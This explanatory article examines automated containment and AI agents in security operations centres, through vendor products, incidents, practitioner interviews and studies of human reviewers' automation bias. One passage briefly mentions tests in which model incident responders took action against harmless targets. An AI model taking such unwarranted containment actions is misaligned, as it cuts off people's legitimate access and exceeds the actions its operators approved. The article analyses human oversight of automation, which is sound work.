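Actions that need approval go into a queue for an analyst to approve or reject. If nobody answers within seven days, the request expires and Defender treats it as rejected, so the file stays where it is. Pending actions in Trend Micro's product also expire after seven days. Criminals take an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine, so a SOC that uses such a queue needs its own rule for following up on unanswered requests much sooner.

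According to Microsoft, customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels. Customers chose their own levels, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap, and expired approval requests may explain some of it too. The figure also leaves out harmless files that Defender removed, and preventing those mistakes is the main reason to require approval.

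### Attack disruption

Defender's second system, automatic attack disruption, acts on accounts and machines. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies what the attacker controls, and contains it. Microsoft lists four main actions. Here is what each would do about the finance clerk's stolen password.

| Action | What Defender does | Effect in the clerk's case |
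|---|---|---|
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the company's directory | The thief and the clerk both lose the account |
| Contain user | Blocks the account on protected devices but leaves it active in the directory | The payroll server refuses the account, if Defender protects that server |
| Contain device | Makes other protected machines refuse to communicate with the device | The payroll server refuses connections from her laptop |
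| Isolate device (in preview) | Makes the device itself block nearly all traffic except to security services | Her laptop is cut off wherever she is |

Defender can automatically isolate only workstations, not the payroll server. It could still contain the server, according to trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, an unsigned blog post that examines Microsoft's documentation in detail. On critical machines, such as the domain controllers that check everyone's logins, Defender blocks only certain kinds of traffic so that essential functions keep running. Payroll servers aren't among the roles that trackr.live lists, so the clerk's employer would have to check how Defender classifies its server.

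Defender's attack disruption contains machines without approval even when an administrator has chosen a "semi" level, according to Microsoft's setup guide. Only "no automated response" exempts a group of devices, and that setting also switches off automated investigation for them. Administrators could easily miss that the semi levels allow containment without approval, because Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* describes the strictest semi level as one where all remediation actions require approval.

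Administrators can also exclude individual accounts and network addresses, although Microsoft advises against it. To turn attack disruption off altogether, a customer has to open a support case and give a reason. Defender then still sends alerts but takes no automatic action.

Attack disruption doesn't ask for approval, so no request can go unanswered. An analyst can release a contained device or account from the incident page, according to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, or choose "Undo" in the list of past actions. Isolation also ends automatically after a period that Microsoft's overview doesn't specify.

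Undoing an action can go wrong in several ways. Some companies regularly run a script that re-enables every current employee's account, and Microsoft warns that this could reactivate an account Defender has just disabled, letting the attacker back in. If a laptop is offline, Defender keeps trying to isolate it for up to three days, according to trackr.live, so a laptop closed on Friday evening could lose its connection when its owner opens it on Sunday. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may also lose contact with Defender's cloud service once isolated, so the command to release it might never arrive.

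### What 99% confidence means

Microsoft claims a confidence level of at least 99% for containment, based on customer data. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, so if the claim is right, at least 99 of every 100 detections that lead to containment are real attacks. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks Defender misses.

A precision of 99% would be good enough for many decisions. In the earlier cost example, acting at once on the payroll server was cheaper whenever the probability of a real attack was above about 92%. But Microsoft's figure is an average and may not hold for a company whose administrators do unusual things. trackr.live similarly notes that false positives depend partly on the activity in each customer's network. Microsoft's own experts also help decide which detections were correct, and there seems to be no published outside check.

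The figure also doesn't measure how much damage a mistake does. If one wrong detection locks a single account and another locks 500, each counts as one error.

Microsoft reduces the risk by first running new detectors in audit mode, where they record detections without acting on them. It then releases them gradually and keeps reviewing what they do.

Microsoft's most detailed example of a fast response is from QNET, a direct-selling company where an employee opened a malicious file. Microsoft reports that Defender isolated the computer 128 seconds after first detecting the attack, taking 102 seconds to reach a decision and 26 to carry it out. An analyst could hardly have investigated and approved a proposal in that time.

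The example is weaker evidence that Defender stopped the attack early. The employee opened the file between 08:30 and 09:22, and Defender first detected the attack at 09:23:20. By then, according to Microsoft's timeline, the attacker's second-stage program was already running. The 128 seconds therefore measure how fast Defender reacted after detecting the attack, and the attacker may have had most of an hour before that. Microsoft also chose this case, and one success doesn't show how often Defender isolates the wrong machine.

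### A correct detection that locks everyone out

*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper published by the SANS Institute, is the nearest thing to an independent test. Enriquez tested whether an attacker could turn Defender's automatic response against the organisation it protects. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a small company network with 18 user accounts and simulated an attacker who was active on several of them. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

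This might not count as a mistake in a measure of precision, because there was (simulated) malicious activity to detect. The harm came from the response, which disabled every account and left no one able to run the network. The result also weakens Microsoft's assurance that a security team can undo any automatic action, because the team needs a working account to do so.

The test was small, and a real company would have more administrators and could exclude one of them from automatic action. The attacker also has to be inside the network already. Even so, locking out the administrators could give the attacker more time, since they would be the ones to respond. Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave attack disruption on and exclude particular users or devices where needed.

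Enriquez also describes a real incident from the spring of 2025 in which staff mistook a correct containment for an attack. Within minutes of an employee typing a password into a phishing site, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they thought an attacker was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. Only further investigation revealed the real cause.

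When Defender contains a threat automatically, it puts a yellow banner on the incident page and tags the incident "Attack Disruption". But an analyst who starts from a user's complaint or a burst of failed logins may not open that page first. People can supervise automatic containment only if they know it has happened, so both the help desk and the SOC need to see these notices.

### Darktrace's two modes

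Unlike Defender's attack disruption, Darktrace lets customers choose whether a person must approve the software's actions. In Human Confirmation mode, the software recommends an action and waits for approval, while in Fully Autonomous mode it acts by itself. Customers can also limit autonomous action to certain times, devices or events, so a SOC could let the software act alone only at night. Darktrace says many organisations start with human confirmation and switch to full autonomy within weeks.

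Darktrace can block a single connection, block all of a device's traffic, or quarantine the device. It can also restrict a device to its "pattern of life", meaning its normal activity. This would suit the clerk's case quite well. Her laptop has never connected to the payroll server, so Darktrace could stop that connection and leave her email working. It would also block the connection if she were legitimately covering for a colleague, but she would lose much less access than if her laptop were isolated.

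Darktrace doesn't seem to publish a technical guide as detailed as Microsoft's, so most of the public evidence comes from its accounts of customer incidents. These describe the trigger as behaviour unusual for the device and give no figure comparable to Microsoft's 99%.

*Hola VPN Abuse* (Kim, 2026) compares two customers hit by similar attacks. Hola VPN can route other people's internet traffic through its users' computers. At the first customer, a computer using Hola downloaded what was probably a malicious program on 22 February 2026. Darktrace's response was triggered, but the customer had chosen Human Confirmation mode, and the computer's suspicious downloads from Hola addresses continued until 4 March. Kim lists what Darktrace would have blocked in Fully Autonomous mode, but doesn't say whether anyone saw the request for approval.

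The second customer used Fully Autonomous mode, and Kim writes that Darktrace disrupted the activity immediately after detecting it. Three of this customer's devices still downloaded a suspected cryptocurrency miner, on 10, 13 and 17 March. Automatic action may have limited what the program did on each device, but it didn't keep the program from reaching the second and third devices.

Darktrace has published similar cases before. In one, an attack in the early hours succeeded while the customer had the software in Human Confirmation mode, which leaves an attacker connected if nobody answers the software's request. In another, from when the product was called Antigena, the software recommended blocking a download and then a stronger response as the attack continued, but it didn't have permission to act.

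These cases are evidence that waiting can do harm. But Darktrace chooses which ones to publish. It has little reason to describe an analyst who saved a company by rejecting a bad recommendation, and it is unlikely to publicize an autonomous block that stopped a customer's business for a morning. The posts therefore can't show which mode does less harm overall.

### When the block expires and the attacker is still there

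Darktrace's blocks are temporary, so a mistaken one can end without anyone having to undo it, but a correct one can end too early. *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook* (Kelly, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation by World Leaks, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it. Darktrace was allowed to act by itself there and at first blocked suspicious connections, but the attack continued after the blocks expired. Darktrace applied more blocks at later stages, but the attackers still copied more than 80 gigabytes of data to a cloud storage service in late December 2025 and encrypted the organisation's data in January.

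The attackers had probably gained access in mid-October, so they had about three months. Kelly doesn't say how long the blocks lasted or what the organisation's staff did during them. Longer blocks might have helped, but the bigger problem was probably that nobody removed the attackers in that time, and automatic blocking doesn't replace that work. Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale. A SOC that relies on temporary blocks should name someone to lift or extend each one before it expires.

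### Products in which an agent takes the action

Attack disruption uses small language models and several other kinds of model only to recognise attacks and choose among preset responses, so it isn't an AI agent.

Microsoft's newer product, Perception, does use agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* describes three types. Red agents look for ways an attacker could get in, blue agents investigate what they find, and green agents take corrective action. According to a Darktrace blog post from November 2026, when Perception became generally available, the agents may act within boundaries the security team has approved, and people approve high-impact actions. Darktrace is a Microsoft partner, so this isn't an independent assessment.

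A green agent may therefore make a correction without approval if the correction is within the customer's limits and isn't high-impact. Those descriptions don't define which actions count as high-impact, so isolating the clerk's laptop might need approval at one company and not at another. Before switching the agents on, a customer needs a list of the exact actions the agents can take and on which machines. Microsoft gives the 99% figure for attack disruption's detectors, not for these agents.

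Petri's *Microsoft Defender Enhances Identity Security with AI-Driven Threat Detection and Response* reports that another Microsoft agent, the Security Alert Triage Agent, sorts large numbers of alerts about accounts into real threats and false positives and explains its decisions to analysts. If analysts skip the alerts it labels false positives, mislabeling a real threat has the same effect as wrongly closing the alert.

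Agents are also harder to test before release than fixed detectors. A vendor can run a detector in audit mode and expect it to treat the same records the same way later. An agent may investigate the same alert differently each time, as Eilertsen and colleagues found in repeated runs, so a good month in audit mode is weaker evidence of how it will perform the next month.

### Two updates that went wrong

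The best-known harm from unattended security software came from faulty updates. The two main cases show how quickly a mistake can spread and how hard it can be to reverse, although neither involved a decision by an AI agent.

On 13 January 2023, Microsoft updated Defender's detection data. After the update, a rule meant to stop Office macros from calling certain Windows functions began to match harmless shortcut files, and Defender deleted them from users' Start menus and taskbars. The programs were still installed, but many people could no longer find them. Only organisations that had set the rule to block rather than audit lost shortcuts.

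Microsoft corrected the detection data the same day, but this only prevented further deletions. It also published a script that recreated the missing shortcuts for common programs, which administrators had to run on their machines. Some shortcuts to less common programs had to be restored in other ways. A product may make it much easier to turn off a bad rule than to repair the damage the rule has done.

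CrowdStrike's failure was far larger. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent new detection content to its Falcon software on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the new content used 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed.

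Many of these computers kept crashing at startup, before they could download the corrected file. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the bad file by hand, and if the disk was encrypted, they first needed its recovery key. Enriquez's test had the same problem, because the failure disabled the accounts that people would have needed to reverse it.

CrowdStrike had tested the content with an automatic checker, but the checker was also faulty. The company then sent the file to all its customers' running Windows machines at once. If it had started with 1% of them and waited, the same mistake might have affected around 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing this kind of content in stages.

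Some customers had set Falcon to run an older version of its software to avoid untested releases, but that setting didn't cover detection content, so their computers received the bad file anyway. An administrator could misread Defender's semi levels in a similar way, since they require approval for cleaning up files but not for containing devices. An organisation can find such gaps before an incident by testing what each setting stops.

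Staged release is just as important for agents. If a vendor replaces the language model behind an agent, every customer's agent may behave differently that same day, even though its permissions haven't changed. The vendor could first give the new model to a few customers and limit it to recommending actions until those customers have compared its recommendations with the old model's. Staging won't prevent every mass failure, because even a well-tested detector can disable every account if an attacker deliberately triggers it.

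### No documented wrong containment by an agent so far

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a language-model agent wrongly containing an account or machine in a working SOC. Enriquez's 2025 incident comes close, but Defender's attack disruption took the action, and the threat was real.

The lack of published accidents is only weak evidence that agents are safe. Perhaps few agents had permission to contain anything until recently, and a company whose agent locks out an employee for an hour has no reason to announce it and might not even record that an agent was responsible. The tests described earlier, in which models acting as incident responders often took action against harmless targets, are a better guide to the risk.

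The clerk's employer can prepare for a mistake without turning off automatic containment. It could let Defender isolate ordinary workstations but exclude one emergency administrator account, so that somebody can still reverse a mass lockout. Because an attacker who stole that account would face no automatic response, the company should keep the account's password offline and page someone whenever anyone uses the account. It should also isolate a test laptop connected through the company VPN and measure how long the team takes to restore it.

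## What security staff say about handing decisions to AI

Companies rarely publish their agents' mistakes, so the people who work in SOCs are an important source on how AI is used there. The most detailed study of their views is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026). It draws on interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, conducted between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviewees were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three red teamers (who attack their own organisation to test its defences) and six managers or chief information security officers (CISOs). All had used language models before.

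The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Each participant listed possible uses for language models on an online whiteboard and placed them on a grid by impact and feasibility. They then drew a flowchart of their ideal workflow with a language model in it, and had to argue against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks the researchers had chosen. The researchers also noted whether each claim came from experience or prediction.

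### Yes to reports, not yet to investigations

Participants came up with 15 uses, which Thurner and colleagues sorted into six groups.

| Group | Examples | What participants thought |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineering | Writing scripts and detection rules | Good for a first draft, but the models mixed up products and didn't know the customer's systems |
| Incident detection | Spotting odd activity in logs, catching phishing emails | Logs are too large and the models too unpredictable; phishing is more promising |
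| Incident analysis | Triage, examining malware, writing search queries | Useful as an assistant, but most didn't want the model to decide |
| Incident response | Planning, writing reports, taking action | Reports are both useful and feasible; people disagreed about taking action |
| Communication | Summaries for executives and customers | A modest benefit |
| Knowledge | Summarising news of threats, explaining unfamiliar logs, training new staff | Almost everyone valued the summaries |

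Report writing was the clearest success. One engineer's SOC was testing AI for this at the time of the interview and wasn't sure the reports would be good enough for customers. The engineer later told the researchers that the SOC now used it regularly.

The main objection to letting a model analyse incidents was that it lacks information about the organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. About half of the participants blamed their own SOC for such errors, saying it hadn't given the model the right data. An agent investigating the finance clerk's login would have the same problem if it didn't have access to her travel bookings.

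Some of the judgements about feasibility may already be out of date. The interviews began in January 2025 and focused on general-purpose models, and newer models have since done well in tests that supply the evidence. But even a better model can't take the backups into account unless somebody provides that information.

### Is a wrongly locked account a big deal?

Participants disagreed most about automatic response. One analyst called it too risky and doubted its feasibility. Another thought delay was more dangerous, saying "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The CISOs said they have to automate because their systems raise billions of alerts a day.

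By the earlier cost comparison, the second analyst is right about the clerk's laptop and probably about her account. The first analyst is right about the payroll server, as long as reviewers catch enough of the mistakes. The two may disagree less than it seems, if the first was thinking of critical systems and the second of ordinary accounts.

Unlocking the account "the next day" is harmless only if the clerk can wait that long. If she was about to run the payroll, everyone's wages could be late. Unlocking it also requires an administrator who can still log in, and there wasn't one in Enriquez's test.

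The CISOs' argument is the weakest of the three as a case for automatic containment. "Billions" probably refers to log records, since even the supercomputing centre's busiest days brought 134,000 alerts. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day. Large companies get far too many alerts for people to triage them all, but only a few lead to a proposed containment. If an agent proposed 50 containments a day and each took five minutes to review, one analyst could review them all in about four hours. The speed of attacks is a much better reason to contain threats automatically.

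One CISO gave an example from their own company, which has more than 150,000 employees and uses a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, where one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The clerk's stolen password could easily raise such an alert. If the model attributed the login to her using a VPN, it would close the alert without asking anyone. High alert volume pushes companies to automate closing alerts more than containing threats.

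### Why over-reliance worried them most

Participants in almost every interview rated over-reliance as the highest risk, above hallucination (a model making things up). They feared that an analyst would believe a wrong "harmless" verdict and miss an attack. False positives have been the traditional complaint in SOCs, but one CISO said the worry had moved "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks".

Participants rated only five risks: over-reliance, hallucination, bias, data leaks and model drift, where a model's performance gets worse over time. Over-reliance scored highest, but other risks might have scored higher if the researchers had included them. Prompt injection wasn't on the list, although many participants brought it up themselves. Participants also read a description of over-reliance as something that may reduce necessary human oversight, which could have raised its score.

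Participants named seven human factors behind over-reliance. The examples in the table apply them to the analyst who reviews the clerk's case.

| Factor | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | A junior analyst doesn't realise how unusual the payroll connection is, and accepts the agent's verdict |
| Familiarisation | After months of reading summaries, the analyst is out of practice at checking the logs |
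| Normalisation | The agent has been right about travelling staff so often that the analyst stops phoning their managers |
| Time pressure | Thirty other requests are waiting, and accepting this one is the quickest way to clear it |
| Burnout and fatigue | At the end of a night shift, the analyst is too tired to question the report |
| Presentation bias | The explanation is wrong, but it is coherent and well written |
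| Identification | The analyst feels that the agent shares the decision, and so feels less responsible for it |

These explanations come from practitioners, and experiments on reviewers are a better test of them. Familiarisation and normalisation are a particular problem because they could get worse as the agent improves. An analyst who has found no mistakes for months has less reason to keep looking than one who finds them every day.

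A SOC manager described how staff might come to hand decisions to a language model. People get used to one in everyday life, start using it at work and find that it does well there too. Then "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They keep skipping it, and eventually the model makes more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. Thurner and colleagues classify this as a prediction, not something the manager had seen, but a few participants admitted that they already don't always check a model's output.

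If the manager is right, a SOC could go from real approval to automatic action without changing any setting. The approval records would still show an analyst's name on every action. The time between opening a request and approving it might reveal the change. If the median falls from four minutes to ten seconds, analysts have probably stopped reading the evidence.

Most participants wanted models to err towards false positives and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, but more false positives add to the time pressure that participants blamed for over-reliance. In the earlier example with 10,000 alerts a day, raising the false-positive rate from 1.2% to 5% would increase false alarms from about 117 to nearly 500. Analysts rushing through the queue might miss a real attack.

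### Safeguards that people recommend but don't use

Almost every participant mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches relevant documents for the model before it answers, but only one had used it. Participants also recommended fine-tuning (training a model further on a SOC's own data), but none had done it. They recommended running models on the company's own machines to prevent leaks, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud services. One CISO said that employees had forwarded work data to private email accounts so they could paste it into ChatGPT.

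Human review was different because participants described it as normal practice. It's also the hardest safeguard to verify in an interview. People can fairly reliably say whether their SOC has installed a retrieval system, but few know how carefully they read the last hundred reports, and those who skim have a reason not to mention it. Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they check.

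The sample was also small and mostly Western European, and the volunteers may have been unusually interested in language models. The conference reviewers were also concerned that the study labels a finding "experience-based" if even one participant had experienced it. The label therefore gives little indication of how common an experience is.

### Analysts who want all or nothing

The interviews suggest that people want AI to assist and a person to make the decisions. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025), a much larger study, surveyed 720 analysts about who should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. Unlike the interviewees, these analysts preferred either fully human or fully automated handling and had little desire for anything in between.

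This dislike is a problem for human approval, which mixes automated and manual work by design. One possible reason for it is that analysts who approve an action are responsible for the result but didn't do the investigation, and may have to repeat much of it to be sure. They would have nothing to check under full automation, and if they had investigated without any automation, they would at least know what they had looked at.

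But an analyst who wants each task handled entirely by software or entirely by people can still want a SOC that uses both. They might want software to isolate laptops without bothering them and people to make every decision about the payroll server. This is close to granting autonomy action by action, but it would leave out the middle cases, such as the clerk's account on payday, where a quick check by a person could be worthwhile.

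Staff preferences also don't show which arrangement is safest. Tilbury and Flowerday recommend introducing automation gradually so that analysts accept it, which is good advice but doesn't help a SOC decide which actions to automate.

### What analysts do with the AI's advice

Two studies recorded what analysts did instead of asking them. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked at eSentire, a company that monitors other firms' networks. They asked for help with commands in about 31% of the queries, typically to find out what a command does, and for help with writing in 22%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

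Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts want evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. That fits the interviews, but the setup could also explain the result. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could not check whether the clerk was travelling, so there was little point in asking it for a verdict on her login.

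The 4% may also understate GPT-4's influence. When an analyst asked what a command did, the answer often included comments on suspicious behaviour and a recommended next step. The analyst could easily adopt that judgement without asking for it. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the study, plans to follow up with two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts.

The second study's setup is much closer to an approval step. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. The agent could search the SOC's systems but not change anything. It drafted a report with a verdict and a recommended action, and an analyst decided what to file. Six experienced analysts used it voluntarily on 108 tickets.

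| Part of the agent's draft | Share of tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| At least some of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommended action | 69% |

These analysts were clearly not approving everything. They often kept the agent's evidence and deleted its recommendation. But their corrections went mostly in one direction. When they changed a verdict, they made it less serious 34 times and more serious only twice, and they never added an action that the agent hadn't recommended. They accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. (The counts of changed and accepted verdicts are calculations from the published totals.)

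The analysts often had good reasons to overrule the agent. Fifteen of the tickets they downgraded from uncertain to benign involved a tunnelling service that students at the university routinely use, and the agent had no access to that information. All 38 benign verdicts may also have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody checked them independently, and if the agent did dismiss a real attack, the analysts didn't catch it. A SOC that tracks only how often its analysts overrule the agent could miss this, because an analyst who often rejects containment may still accept every closure.

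The study also complicates the findings of the survey of 720 analysts, because its participants chose to use a mixed arrangement. At first, they used it for only three tickets in more than four weeks. Researchers then added screenshots of the original records to the drafts, so that analysts could confirm a claim without repeating the search, and analysts used the arrangement for 105 tickets over about two months. Analysts may dislike mixed arrangements mainly when checking the AI's work takes as long as doing it themselves. This explanation is tentative, because the study had only six analysts and researchers were on hand to help them.

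### How much autonomy organisations say they grant

Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% require a person's approval, and 13% let AI only recommend actions. Darktrace and a partner, AimPoint Group, surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025. Most were managers or executives, and only 8% were "IT security operator, analyst, or incident responder".

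The answers depended a lot on the respondent's job:

| What AI may do | Everyone | CISOs | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act independently | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| Act with approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| Only recommend | 13% | 5% | 27% |

Darktrace suggests that leaders overestimate how advanced their SOCs are. That may be true, but the CISOs and analysts may also work at different kinds of organisation. Either way, a sample of mostly managers would probably give a higher figure for autonomy than a sample of analysts.

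The 14% could still be too low. Defender's attack disruption disables accounts without human approval, so any SOC that has it switched on belongs in the first group. Many respondents may have thought only of newer AI tools, or chosen "with approval" because that is how most of their actions work. Respondents could choose only one level for the whole SOC, so a team that isolates laptops automatically but requires approval for servers had no accurate answer.

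A later survey by Strike48, which also sells AI for SOCs, gives much higher figures for AI autonomy. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*, 30% of teams give their agents high or full autonomy and 23% let them act within set limits. In the other 47%, people carry out the actions or approve them first. Strike48's first two groups, 53% in total, would probably both fall into Darktrace's first group, which was 14%.

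Some of that gap may be real growth, since the surveys were months apart. But there are reasons to be cautious about Strike48's results. It polled 534 leaders in only three countries and found that 74% had deployed agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that another vendor, Flashpoint, found only 25% active use at about the same time. Growth can't explain that difference, so the companies must have asked different people or meant different things by "deployed".

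Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 people at a large international financial organisation and found that staff made little use of the AI tools available to them, partly because they mistrusted the tools and worried about their jobs. A manager there could truthfully report that the SOC had deployed AI even though most of its analysts worked without it.

The clerk's employer can get a better answer about its own SOC by listing what each product is allowed to do without approval and comparing the list with the action logs. It should then show the list to both the CISO and the analysts, since different parts may surprise them.

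## Whether human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

The staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed worried that analysts would stop questioning the AI. Because of this automation bias, an analyst may follow wrong advice, for example by approving the isolation of the clerk's laptop when she really is covering payroll for a colleague. An analyst may also miss an attack because the software didn't flag it. An approval step can catch a missed attack only if people review closures as well as containments.

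People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In a SOC, this can leave an attacker connected.

### How to measure a catch rate

Experimenters choose cases whose correct answers they know, arrange for the AI to get some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong answers reviewers reject. They also need to count how many correct answers reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every mistake.

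Comparing reviewers with a group that works without the AI shows how much of the problem is bias toward the AI's verdict. If the comparison group gets the same cases wrong just as often, the cases were hard. The reason for an error doesn't change the cost calculation, since a needless payroll outage costs the same either way. It does affect which fix will work, because hiding the AI's verdict from the reviewer can remove bias but can't make a hard case easier.

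### A trial with 167 analysts

The best evidence from security work comes from Microsoft's randomised trial of its own phishing agent, which sorts the suspicious emails that employees report. In the trial (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*), 167 outside security analysts each judged whether 25 real emails were malicious. One group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and could read its reasons, a control group of 52 worked without it, and the remaining 59 got the emails in the agent's order but didn't know an agent was involved. The analysts' pay depended partly on speed and accuracy.

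The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by reversing its verdict and attaching a reason taken from another email. Each analyst's queue had one attack wrongly marked as safe and one harmless email wrongly marked as an attack.

| Email and agent's verdict | Emails per analyst | Wrong decisions, verdict shown | Wrong decisions, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, correctly called malicious | 4 | 12% | 18% |
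| Attack, wrongly called harmless | 1 | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, correctly called harmless | 19 | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 1 | 54% | 48% |

(Some of these figures are the published percentages subtracted from 100.)

Analysts who saw the agent's verdict caught 54% of the attack emails it had wrongly cleared, while the control group caught 83% of the same kind of email. This gap of 29 percentage points is strong evidence of automation bias.

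The catch rate for false alarms was even lower, at 46%, but the control group did almost as badly, so these emails seem to have been hard to judge with or without the agent. Bono concludes that analysts weren't rubber-stamping the agent's malicious verdicts. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one false alarm, and the data would still be consistent with a 20-point rise in wrong decisions.

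Reviewing the agent's verdicts didn't improve them overall. The agent alone would have missed one attack and raised one false alarm per queue. Based on the published rates, the analysts who reviewed its verdicts missed 0.9 attacks and raised 3.2 false alarms. They caught about half of the attacks the agent had marked as harmless, but they also overturned some correct verdicts, so they missed almost as many attacks as the agent would have alone. Analysts still did better with the agent than without it, since the control group raised about seven false alarms per queue.

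These rates also make approval look less attractive in the earlier payroll example. A catch rate of 46% is well above the 12% needed to make asking for approval worthwhile if we ignore wrong refusals. But if reviewers also reject 12% of correct proposals, asking saves $55,200 in needless outages and costs $56,020 in delay, wrong refusals and reviewing time, so asking and not asking are practically equal. The dollar figures are invented, and judging an email isn't the same as judging a containment, but the comparison suggests that a SOC should measure wrong refusals as carefully as wrong approvals.

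The trial may overstate how well people catch real mistakes. Bono made the false all-clears from attacks that the agent had recognised, and the attacks that fool an agent are probably harder for people to recognise too. On the other hand, the analysts in the trial couldn't phone the person who reported the email, whereas the clerk's analyst can phone her manager.

### Why the approval rate tells a manager so little

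A high approval rate could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers are careless. Suppose an agent proposes 100 containments and 95 of them are right. A perfect reviewer approves 95%, but so does a reviewer who rejects five at random. A reviewer who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

Bono's figures show how misleading the approval rate can be. Four of the five malicious verdicts in each queue were right, so a perfect reviewer would have approved 80% of them. The analysts approved about 81%, but they accepted more than half of the false alarms and rejected some verdicts that had correctly identified attacks. They approved about 84% of the harmless verdicts, while a perfect reviewer would have approved 95%. A manager who saw only the 84% might conclude that the analysts were too suspicious, although they had approved nearly half of the verdicts that wrongly cleared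 attacks.

A change in the approval rate can still be a useful warning. If approvals rise from 85% to 99% and the agent hasn't changed, someone should find out why. Shorter reading times are another warning, though an experienced analyst may need only seconds for a simple request. To measure what share of the agent's mistakes reviewers catch, the SOC needs cases where it already knows whether the proposed action is right.

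### Other studies of security work

In *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) review 48 articles on automation in SOCs. They describe the field as dominated by technical work and say earlier reviews had not discussed bias, complacency and trust. Among other things, they recommend telling analysts how reliable a tool has been over time, as well as its confidence level for the current alert.

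Telling reviewers how often the AI is right is sensible, but it isn't enough by itself. Bono told the analysts that the agent's harmless verdicts were right about 95% of the time, and they still accepted 46% of the wrong ones. Analysts who are told this have a good reason to accept a verdict, especially when speed affects their pay.

Reviewers' trust in an AI tool may also depend on whether it makes mistakes early. In Malamas and Koutras (2026), *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, participants triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool that sometimes gave misleading recommendations. Participants who saw correct recommendations early often moved towards accepting nearly all of them, while those who saw a misleading one early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool, even after it improved. Confident wording also made participants more likely to accept a recommendation.

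These findings are plausible but weakly supported. Malamas and Koutras don't report the number of participants or effect sizes, and some participants weren't professional analysts. They also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which makes it unclear how only some participants encountered an early error.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, appear to have much stronger numbers, but no analyst took part. They simulated analysts as fixed rules applied to a detection model's confidence scores. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, an alert is worth escalating whenever

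10*p* > 1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability of an attack, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. With one of their two detection models, a simulated analyst who escalated only above a raw score of 70% missed 32,490 attacks. One who used the 9% threshold on corrected scores missed 2,286, but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

The improvement comes almost entirely from the rules that Chowdhury and Tanvir assigned to the analysts. They have a protocol for an experiment with 40 people but have not run it yet. The calculation is still useful for designing a screen, because "15% likely to be an attack" looks like a reason to close an alert even when the costs justify escalating it.

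### Cadets and pathologists

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

On the easier aircraft, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% and 18.2%. So even the public resisted wrong advice about 82% of the time, far more often than Bono's analysts did.

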